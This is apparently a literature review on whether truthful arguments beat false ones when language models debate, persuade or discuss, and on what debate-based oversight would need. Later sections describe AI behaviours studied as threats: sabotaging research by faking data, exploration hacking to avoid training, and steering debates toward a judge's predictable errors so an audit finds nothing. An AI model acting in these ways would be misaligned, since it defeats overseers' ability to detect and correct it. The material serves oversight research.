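When Kenton and colleagues trained models to argue before a weak judge, the judge's verdicts became more reliable once the proposer could answer the critic's bluffs. But arguments often go unanswered. A model may read a misleading web page or adopt another model's conclusion, and people usually get a chatbot's advice without a second chatbot disputing it. Irving and colleagues expected truth to win because an opponent would refute lies. Without an opponent, any advantage for truth has to come from the argument itself or from what the listener already knows.

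### One speech for each side

Agarwal and Khanna kept both sides but gave each only one speech. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a test whose authors chose false answers that many people believe. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a language model received the right answer, that they can, and explained it. A second copy argued that they can't, because they have a unique immune system. A third copy read both speeches in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna ran this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with word limits from 30 to 300.

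Their persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second version gives confident verdicts more weight. Let $c_i$ be the judge's confidence on question $i$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the false answer and 0 if it picks the true one. Then

$$\text{confidence-weighted override rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The confidence figure is the judge's own rating multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its preferred verdict. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$.

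Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three questions out of ten, so the plain override rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.8 when it is wrong and 0.4 when it is right, the weighted rate is $2.4/(2.4+2.8)$, or 46%. Swapping the two confidence levels gives a weighted rate of 18%. So the weighted rate can rise without any new mistakes if the judge becomes less sure of its correct verdicts.

Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates when speeches were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer speeches, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B and, by the 300-word limit, for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B. It stayed fairly low for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but that model reported high confidence when it was wrong. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short speeches omit details the judge needs and that long ones leave more room for rhetoric. But both speeches got longer at the same time,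 so the experiment cannot show which speech's length made the difference.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found no best length for an argument. Seven models read arguments of one to ten sentences against answers they had got right. On average, the models switched answers 47% to 50% of the time at every length. Two small Qwen models switched about 10 percentage points more often with the longest arguments than with the shortest. GPT-5.1 switched about 4 points less often with the longest, which could be chance.

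The override rate also isn't a fair measure of truth's advantage, because the two sides had different instructions. The copy with the right answer had to stay neutral, while the copy with the false one had to be forceful and emotional and admit no doubt. A second run with the instructions swapped would have separated the effect of style from the effect of truth. The judges may also have already favored some of the misconceptions, since small models pick up popular errors from their training text, and no judge saw the two answers without the speeches. So the results show that small models will sometimes prefer a confidently argued misconception to a plain statement of fact. They provide little evidence about the effect of the lack of replies, which made no difference to the judges in Arnesen and colleagues' study.

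### One side only

Tan and colleagues removed the opposing speech too, but they tested persuasion in both directions. In their test, DuET-PD, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then receives three messages in a row, which argue for a tempting wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. After each message the researchers ask the question again, but they don't keep that exchange in the conversation. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the messages in advance, using six techniques such as citing evidence, appealing to experts or arousing fear. A seventh version only repeated the answer.

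Some of the questions tested knowledge of professional and academic subjects. The others came from a safety test where the safe answer is the correct one.

| Listener | Questions | Right at the start | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | Safety | 85.2% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
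| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Average of nine models | Knowledge | 38.9% | 93.2% | 79.3% |
| Average of nine models | Safety | 70.4% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell to 27.3% under misleading pressure. Its initial accuracy was 55.9%, so it lost about half of its correct answers. Correct arguments raised its accuracy to 93.5%. All nine models accepted corrections to their knowledge more readily than falsehoods, though for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was tiny. On the safety questions, five of the seven open models were easier to talk out of a safe answer than into one.

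In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) used actual disagreements between models instead of arguments written on request. They gave eight models questions from five multiple-choice tests, found pairs that disagreed, and showed one model the other's reasoning as a challenge. One question asked which fallacy someone commits by responding to an argument with "Yeah, right. Like that's ever going to happen." Llama 4 Maverick chose an appeal to indignation. It was then shown the reasoning of DeepSeek V3, which had correctly chosen "horse laugh", the fallacy of mocking an argument instead of answering it.

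When models saw the challenger's full reasoning, they gave up an average of 66.4% of their wrong answers and 45.2% of their right ones. Every model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones in every format. But the false arguments came from models that had made sincere mistakes, and a model trying to deceive might be more persuasive.

True answers may have had other advantages in both studies. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, so it would give them up more easily even if the arguments against them were no better. Confidence also mattered in Jones and colleagues' experiments with people, where truth had a clear advantage only when listeners were already very confident of their first answer. In Kim and Khashabi's study, the true arguments may also have been better written. When the listener was right, the challenge had to come from a model that had got the question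 wrong, so weaker models supplied more of the false arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the reasoning in 319 of these disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the listener's own reasoning when the listener switched answers, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

### What the arguments add

If truth's advantage came from the arguments, it should shrink when the persuader gives none. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with people, a bare statement of the answer gave truth no advantage. But when Kim and Khashabi showed models only the challenger's answer, in the same formal style as the full reasoning, the models gave up 31.7% of their wrong answers and only 16.4% of their right ones. Adding the reasoning raised these figures by 35 and 29 percentage points, so it helped truth only a little more than falsehood.

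In Tan and colleagues' results, citing evidence didn't help truth more than falsehood. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it raised the success of corrections by 7.7 points and of falsehoods by 8.7, compared with simply repeating the answer. The open models changed their answers about as often after simple repetition as after reasoned argument. In Kim and Khashabi's study, the most persuasive challenge was a casual "The answer should be C", which overturned 92.9% of wrong answers and 75.7% of right ones.

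Much of truth's advantage therefore seems to come from what the listener knows. That is a problem for supervision, because a judge overseeing a stronger model will often know too little to tell a good correction from a bad one.

Kim and Khashabi also presented the same disagreements without a conversation. The model saw its own answer and the challenger's side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. It gave up 56% of its wrong answers and 31% of its right ones. Compared with the full challenge in conversation, it kept more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, but the gain was larger than the loss. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often when it saw the answers side by side.

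### A persuasive truth and a falling score

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, accuracy fell even though truth was more persuasive than falsehood. The advantage truth needs to raise accuracy depends on how often the listener starts out right. Suppose a listener answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then always hears the case against its answer. If it is persuaded by half of the corrections and a fifth of the deceptive arguments, truth is 2.5 times as persuasive as falsehood. The listener corrects 10 of its 20 wrong answers but abandons 16 of its 80 right ones, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

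In general, let $a$ be the listener's accuracy at the start, $s_T$ the rate at which it gives up wrong answers for true ones, and $s_F$ the rate at which it gives up right answers for false ones. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,s_T-a\,s_F,$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{s_T}{s_F}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

More accurate listeners have more to lose from constant opposition. A listener that starts at 50% accuracy gains from any truth advantage. One that starts at 80% gains only if truth is more than four times as persuasive as falsehood, and at 90% truth has to be more than nine times as persuasive.

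On DuET-PD's safety questions, for example, corrections were 2.1 times as likely to succeed with GPT-4o as misleading arguments were. Even so, challenging every answer would have lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 78.5%. On the knowledge questions, corrections were only 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but challenging every answer would have raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 65.0%, because it had many more mistakes to correct. For the average model in Kim and Khashabi's study, challenges that give full reasoning in a conversation raise accuracy only if it starts below about 59%. About half the answers in their sample were right, so the challenges improved accuracy. At the same rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would become less accurate.

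Few listeners hear only opposing arguments. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the persuader was GPT-4o mini, which tried a question and simply reported its conclusion, right or wrong. The listener model had the same question and the material needed to answer it, such as passages of text or a database's layout. It answered once alone and once after reading GPT-4o mini's message.

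Kimi K2.6 alone answered 172 of 200 questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. After reading messages from GPT-4o mini, it corrected 7 of its 28 mistakes (25%) but changed 19 of its 172 right answers to wrong ones (11%), so its accuracy fell by about six points. The 25% understates how persuasive true messages were, because GPT-4o mini was wrong on half the questions, and its wrong messages couldn't correct Kimi's mistakes. Correct answers can also be missing from group discussions. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that 49% of the models that started wrong, and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, had no peer with the right answer.

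Across five listener models and five sets of questions, Gong and colleagues found that messages overturned 11% of the answers the listener would have got right without them, and 32% in the worst case. When the listener had its own evidence, messages corrected about as many answers as they overturned. In 77 of the 82 losses they examined closely, the listener had copied the wrong answer from the message. Two of the stronger models cited the correct evidence in their written reasoning and then followed the message anyway. An opponent in a debate could have pointed to that evidence, but these models had already found it.

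Gong and colleagues also rewrote messages to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping the citations and the step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of listener and test, the listener's accuracy rose when they turned a wrong conclusion into a right one and fell when they did the reverse. Messages with wrong conclusions still lowered accuracy when the listener answered before reading them, or was told to give priority to its own evidence. Hiding every message wouldn't have solved the problem, because the listener would have lost the correct ones too.

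### Tests that use only falsehoods

Many studies measure only how often a model gives in to a false argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. Models gave in more often, by an average of 7 percentage points, when the researchers told them that the argument was their own from an earlier session.

Such figures are useful to anyone worried about manipulation, but, like any success rate for falsehoods alone, they can't show whether truth has an advantage, because a model can score well by resisting everything. Tan and colleagues produced a model that did almost exactly this by training Llama 3.1 8B to refute misleading arguments without ever showing it a valid correction. On the safety questions, it then gave up only 0.7% of its right answers and accepted only 1.2% of corrections. It would rank far ahead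 of every other model in a test that used only falsehoods.

Tests of persuaders have the same limitation. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, one model posed as a scholar of European cultural history and convinced GPT-4o that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, though he had worked in Munich. The researchers then trained models to choose the most effective of eleven such tactics for each false claim, and the models became more persuasive. No model used the tactics to argue for Munich to a listener that believed Roth had worked in Paris. The training may have made models better at arguing for any claim, in which case it gave falsehood no added advantage over truth.

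### Teaching a listener to resist and to yield

Tan and colleagues also trained a version of Llama on both misleading and valid arguments. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred response refuted the argument if it was misleading and accepted it if it was valid. They tested the trained model on questions that were not in the training data.

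| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Told to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained to resist and to yield | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

On the safety questions, the balanced training turned a 22-point disadvantage for right answers into a 56-point advantage. This was partly because the model had learned which answers were safe. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. On the knowledge questions, its accuracy stayed at about 37%, and it still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers. Training can teach a model to refute false claims and accept true ones, but the model still has to work out which claims are true.

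The conflict between resisting and learning persists in much newer models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added one sentence to multiple-choice questions in which either the user or a credible source, such as a textbook, endorsed an answer. The model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the sentence endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. These rates combine true and false suggestions, so they measure how open each model is to persuasion, not how well it tells truth from falsehood.

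Instructions not to defer to users also made models less receptive to credible sources. To look for a cause, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models. The models then accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources too, although their other abilities were largely intact. This may help explain why Llama rejected almost everything after being trained only to resist.

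The models in this study gave more weight to sources that seemed reliable. This would favour truth if reliable sources were hard to imitate, but they aren't when nobody checks. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models almost as much as a real result from the tool.

People can learn which adviser to trust if someone tells them the right answer after each conversation, but an adviser that has earned their trust can then mislead them more easily. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants received this feedback on four conversations with an AI assistant. In a fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that they had given confidently. It persuaded 67% of them if it had been right all four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong all four times.

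## One mistaken model among its peers

In a peer discussion, which has no judge, a model with a wrong answer can mislead the others, but they can also correct it. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a single adversary can lower a group's accuracy. That adversary was trying to persuade the others, so the result doesn't show how far a false answer spreads when the model defending it is only mistaken.

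### A false statement in one model's reading

Becker and colleagues tested sincere mistakes in groups of three copies of the same open model, either Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. The questions tested factual knowledge, moral judgement and common sense. For each question, Llama wrote a short false statement meant to lead a reader to a wrong answer. One question asked which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia. According to the false statement, the country with code 856 had a long-standing cultural exchange with Vietnam, and tourists often confused the two countries' codes.

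One member of the group received the statement as extra information, without a warning that it might be false. The discussions used only statements that two models had rated as supporting a wrong answer. The members spoke in a fixed order, and each tried to improve the group's current draft. The group's answer was either the result of a vote or the last speaker's answer.

Groups with one misinformed member stayed fairly accurate, but they were never reliably more accurate than a vote without discussion. Becker and colleagues made this comparison by taking three copies of a model that never spoke to each other, giving one of them the same false statement, and counting the majority answer. On moral questions, discussion was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, even when the group ended with a vote. Discussion gave the misinformed copy a chance to persuade the other two, which could otherwise outvote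 it.

Discussion usually did better than the silent vote when two or all three members had read the false statement, by up to 24 points when the group voted. Members that had kept the right answer may have persuaded the rest. But discussion members also had several turns to reconsider, and the silent copies did not, which may explain part of the gain.

### How the false answer spread

The misinformed member was not unusually persuasive. Becker and colleagues measured how often uninformed members that disagreed with another member after the first turn had switched to that member's answer by the second. Depending on the model and the test, these uninformed members switched to the misinformed member's answer in 10% to 32% of cases, and to another uninformed member's answer in 26% to 71%. There was no reliable difference between the second and third turns.

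The misinformed member was more influential overall because it disagreed much more often, 50% to 93% of the time with a given peer, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed member. For example, if it disagrees with a peer in 70% of discussions and wins that peer over in 20% of those, it converts the peer in 14% of all discussions. An uninformed member that disagrees in 15% of discussions and wins the peer over in half of those converts the peer in 7.5%.

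Peers also adopted the misinformed member's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. When the misinformed member spoke first, the others saw its answer before giving their own, so those that still disagreed had already rejected it once, which was not the case when it spoke last.

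Being false therefore did not in itself help an answer spread. But these figures do not establish that being true helped either. The uninformed dissenters were usually right, so the members that disagreed with them were usually wrong, and perhaps less sure of their answers. Lower confidence may also explain why lone listeners give up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### A true statement instead

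Becker and colleagues also ran discussions in which one member or all three read a true statement supporting the right answer. On the common-sense questions, informing one member produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from informing all three. Misinforming one member caused only 25% to 28% of the damage from misinforming all three. By this measure, true information spread through a group better than false information.

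The advantage is uncertain because the models already answered most questions correctly. Informing all three members raised accuracy by only 5 to 8 points, so a difference of a point or two changes the percentages a lot. The advantage was smaller on factual questions, and GLM did not show it.

The groups did not move towards the truth as they talked, either. The table shows how many members held the false answer in discussions with one misinformed member. The ranges cover the three models, and the last column combines their midpoints.

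| Questions | Misinformed member, turn 1 → turn 3 | Each other member, turn 1 → turn 3 | Average over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30–35% → 13–20% | 3–10% → 11–18% | 15% → 15% |
| Moral | 53–64% → 31–47% | 16% → 26–31% | 30% → 32% |
| Common sense | 36–51% → 26–42% | 16–20% → 23–26% | 27% → 28% |

The misinformed member often dropped the false answer, but its peers picked it up at about the same overall rate. This can make majority votes less accurate even when the total number of mistaken members stays the same. For example, if nine of ten groups of three each have one mistaken member, every vote is right. If discussion leaves three groups unanimously wrong and the rest entirely correct, there are still nine mistaken members, but three votes are now wrong.

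When Becker and colleagues warned every member that extra information might be unreliable, accuracy in groups with one misinformed member rose by 6 to 10 points on some tests. Accuracy did not reliably fall when the information was true. The warning also asked members to check the information against their own knowledge, which may have made it less harmful than simply telling a model to resist persuasion.

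### Majorities and minorities

A misinformed member usually starts in the minority, but a group's majority can also be wrong. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) compared the two situations using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Most teams had three models of different strengths. The teams discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model revised its solution to the whole puzzle.

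Models that agreed with a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Those in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6%. The stronger models were much more likely to leave a wrong majority than a right one, while the weakest left either kind at nearly the same rate. Some of the wrong majorities may never have seen the right answer, since the third model could have chosen the other wrong role.

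Wu and colleagues also found that models kept a correct minority view more readily than they corrected a wrong one. This could reflect an advantage for truth or just stubbornness, since the finding fits both of the following cases. If models keep 70% of correct minority views and correct 50% of wrong ones, they abandon correct views less often than wrong ones (30% against 50%). If they keep 60% and correct 30%, they abandon correct views more often (40% against 30%). Carro and colleagues had panels of judges deliberate after a debate, and correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones in some panels and less often in others.

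The teams solved far more puzzles after discussion. On puzzles with four characters, their success rate rose from 17% to 69%. But each model had reconsidered its solution at least four times by then, and there was no comparison group of models that reconsidered alone. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek R1, rate how sound the arguments were. Models that followed the highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time. However, DeepSeek saw the correct solution before rating them, so it may have rated arguments highly because they led to the right answer.

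Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made the missing comparison between discussion and solitary reconsideration. Three copies of a small open model answered questions about knowledge, morality and safety, then discussed them for three rounds. In a second condition, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, discussion raised the majority's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over the initial vote. For Llama 3.1, the gain was 0.5 points and unreliable. Discussion also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than solitary reconsideration did.

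Conformity helps explain why accuracy barely changed. Groups that began split two to one and became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, which is the answer a vote would have produced anyway. Discussion can improve on the vote only in the remaining cases, and only if correct minorities win more often than incorrect ones.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how much independent evidence a group's agreement provides. If $\rho$ is the correlation between members in whether they answer correctly, three members are worth

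$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. That is three if their errors are unrelated, two if the correlation is 0.25, and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided the group, three members were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of thinking alone. A supervisor who sees three models agree after a long discussion has little more evidence than one model's answer would provide.

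### Adding a different model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might contribute more than another copy. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three copies with a different model and measured the effect on the other two. The new model either took part honestly or had instructions to defend a wrong answer.

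On hard maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B changed only 12% of its answers in the first round of discussion with copies of itself. It changed 42% when the group included an honest GPT-OSS-120B and 44% when the group included a misleading one. Whether GPT-OSS-120B was honest made almost no difference to how often Llama changed its answers, but it largely determined whether those changes were improvements.

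Nilayam and colleagues emphasise the share of changes that were harmful, which was 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the misleading one. But they count a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, so accuracy is a clearer measure. The table shows the accuracy of the two original members before and after discussion. The last two columns show the net gain as a share of the answers that started wrong, and the net loss as a share of those that started right.

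| Original members and newcomer | With honest newcomer | With misleading newcomer | Wrong answers corrected, net | Right answers lost, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, joined by GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% → 71.1% | 43.7% → 21.8% | 49% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, joined by GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9% → 81.4% | 76.5% → 74.5% | 23% | 3% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, joined by Gemma with 2 billion | 42.5% → 43.7% | 42.2% → 33.2% | 2% | 21% |

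GPT-4.1 accepted many corrections and hardly any falsehoods. The larger Llama was about equally open to both, and the tiny Llama lost far more to a misleading newcomer than it gained from an honest one. The comparison somewhat understates truth's advantage, because an honest newcomer also makes mistakes, and the small Gemma probably made a lot of them. Even so, the results suggest truth's advantage depends on how well the listeners can check what they hear. The tiny Llama also worked on easier, grade-school problems, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

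It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from mixing models. GPT-OSS-120B is much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, so Llama may have gained because its peer was more capable rather than because it was a different model. The smaller gain for GPT-4.1, which started out much more accurate, fits this explanation. Testing the effect of diversity would require adding models that differ from the original ones but are no more capable.

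Nilayam and colleagues also tried bringing an honest newcomer into groups that already contained a misleading copy. In Llama groups without the newcomer, at least one honest member ended up wrong on 31% of the problems that all honest members had first answered correctly. Replacing one honest Llama with GPT-OSS-120B cut this to 6%, partly because the newcomer counted as an honest member and was itself less likely to switch to a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 groups also improved, but by less.

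### The pull of an answer and the pull of an argument

A model may change its answer because a peer gave a good argument or just because the peer disagreed. If disagreement alone causes most changes, the quality of the arguments can do little to favour the truth.

To separate the two, Batra and colleagues took cases in which a model had answered $X$ and a peer had answered $Y$. They measured how strongly the model preferred the peer's answer as

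$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. They then compared the model's preference after it saw no message from the peer with its preference after it saw only the peer's answer, only the reasoning, or both. For Qwen, the answer alone raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by 1.8. The reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7. The full message multiplied them by about 7.

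Reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. Batra and colleagues report Llama's share only for questions about values, where it was 66%. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers created the reasoning-only message by deleting just the line with the final answer, and the remaining text often gives the answer away. The experiment still suggests that models respond to more than the fact that a peer disagrees.

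So argument quality could favour truth. We don't know whether it did in this study, because Batra and colleagues do not separate the effect of reasoning for right answers from the effect of reasoning for wrong ones. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments with one persuader and one listener, adding reasoning made both right and wrong answers more persuasive, and the gain was only slightly larger for right answers.

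Part of a message's influence came from who was said to have written it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the listener's own earlier answer, without changing its wording, the odds of the listener favouring it rose by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. This effect helps false arguments as much as true ones.

Nilayam and colleagues varied what a misleading copy of GPT-4.1 told two honest copies, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent difference in the harm it did. This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning matters. They suggest that the harm comes from having a peer committed to a wrong answer, whatever the quality of its argument. But the misleading copy had little effect overall. The honest copies lost right answers on 9.1% of eligible problems when it was present, compared with 8.7% in groups with no misleading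 copy. With an effect this small and only 100 problems for each version, the test could hardly have detected a difference between good and bad arguments.

Even when a model is persuaded by its peer's reasoning, it may not examine that reasoning carefully. Batra and colleagues stopped models that were about to change their answer and made them choose before writing any reasoning of their own. In discussions, Qwen already chose the answer it would later switch to 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it was reconsidering alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. A model can do some checking while it reads, but in many of these cases it wrote its reasoning after settling on its peer's answer.

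## What debate-based oversight needs from a truth advantage

Most of these experiments measure how often the true answer wins. A developer who wants to rely on debate must also show that it wins often enough, and on the right questions, for the trained model to be safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what that argument would have to contain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and one, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal.

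### The chain of claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In Buhl and colleagues' setting, an AI company has a model that is slightly better than people at AI research. The model runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and about 12 hours later it returns a paper that would take a person a week or two to produce. The company then resets the datacentre. The model could sabotage the research, for example by faking data, so to prevent this the company trains it through debate and continues the training while the model is in use.

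The developer has to defend four claims, and most of them depend on honest arguments winning.

| What the developer has to show | Does it assume that honest arguments win? |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | Not directly, but training must be able to find the winning strategy |
| A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases | Yes, this is the truth advantage itself |
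| That share stays small while the model is at work | Yes, because the same kind of debate supplies the continued training |
| Mistakes that rare cannot cause serious harm | Partly, because debates also check the finished paper |

The first claim could fail even if honest arguments would win, because a model might avoid making them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. The model doesn't try a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in September 2026 that weaker judges slow the removal of deliberate underperformance. Training can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as it did when Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate with very small models.

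For the second claim, the developer can't check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a procedure, far too long to run in practice, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a human judge the end of each line of argument. The developer must show that one debate gives nearly the same result as this procedure, and that the procedure usually reaches the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go, in which one game between strong players is evidence about who would win if someone could explore every move.

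Even the full procedure could go wrong if judges make systematic mistakes, which won't average out over training as random ones should. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between sub-claims. One sub-claim might be that a model is "safe", meaning that it passed every test, and another that the company may release "safe" models, meaning harmless ones. A judge who sees only one sub-claim at a time could accept both. Some older protocols catch this by cross-examining the debaters, but prover-estimator debate does not.

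The fourth claim depends on the model taking fewer bad actions in a run than a disaster requires. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.5% of them, or about ten, are bad. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, a single run is probably safe, and the reset stops the model from continuing in the next one. Buhl and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that every mistake does as much harm as it could. But if one or two bad actions are enough for a disaster, the fourth claim fails however pessimistic the counting is. The third fails too, because further training comes too late to undo the damage.

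Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished system.

### How much advantage each use needs

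A developer can use debate to label individual answers, to train a model to answer accurately, or to train a model to be honest in everything it says. These uses need different things from a truth advantage.

Using debate to label individual answers requires a large truth advantage, because someone will act on each verdict. The labels' reliability also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. With one pair of models that Elasky and colleagues tested on code, the judge accepted about 95% of right programs and 33% of wrong ones after a debate. If 80 of 100 programs are right, this judge would accept 76 right programs and about 7 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted programs would be right. If only 20 are right, it would accept 19 right programs and about 26 wrong ones, so most of the accepted programs would be wrong. Harder tasks produce more wrong answers, so the same advantage gives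 less reliable labels on the tasks where supervisors most need help.

Training towards accurate answers can work with a much smaller advantage, since the judge only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. But the advantage has to survive the training and hold for every kind of question the model can recognise. Suppose that on 95% of questions the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while on the other 5% it accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Right answers lead by 37 percentage points on average, but a model that can recognise the 5% will learn to answer those questions wrongly.

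Training a model to be honest in everything it says is the most demanding use of debate, because honesty has to be the best strategy in every role. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires a game in which both debaters do best by being honest. The game Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026 also rewarded the critic for attacking correct solutions, so it doesn't meet this requirement, and their result doesn't support the safety case in its present form.

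Current debate protocols also ignore the difference between accuracy and honesty. They penalize a model that is honest but wrong. UK AISI's research agenda lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem, partly because a protocol that rewarded honesty instead of correctness might work under weaker conditions. Conversely, a paper can mislead without containing a false sentence, and Buhl and colleagues admit that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss this.

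### When the model chooses where the judge errs

Theoretical guarantees for training usually limit the share of cases in which a model fails, and treat those failures as random. UK AISI's agenda points out that the worst case for safety is a model that can control which cases it fails in.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and on 20 of them a false answer would beat the true one before the judge. Ten of the 1,000 questions determine whether the company can safely release its next model. If the 20 questions the judge gets wrong are random, there is an 82% chance that none of these ten is among them, and practically no chance that all ten are. But a model that can predict where the judge errs might steer all ten debates toward those errors and answer the other 990 questions truthfully. It would then be right 99% of the time, and an auditor who checked 50 answers at random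 would have a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The remaining mistakes are concentrated where human review is weakest, even if the model didn't plan this and has no wish to deceive anyone.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial defence against systematic errors by the judge. If researchers trust the judge on all but 1% of questions but don't know which 1%, the debater attacking a claim is allowed to mark up to 1% of questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors on up to 1% of questions.

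It is hard to decide what the 1% is a share of. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end up asking them mostly strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. Another problem, raised by a reader of the proposal, is that the judgements that matter to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the attacker might be able to overrule every one of them and defeat a true claim.

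### When the model outgrows its judge

A judge will probably have more blind spots when the debaters are far more capable than it is. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability widens. They measured a model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. An Elo gap of 400 points between two models means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

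Engels and colleagues then had models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. They rated each model separately for each role in each game. The difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's predicts the Guard's chance of winning, by the formula Khan and colleagues used for debaters. In debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who wins by choosing the right answer.

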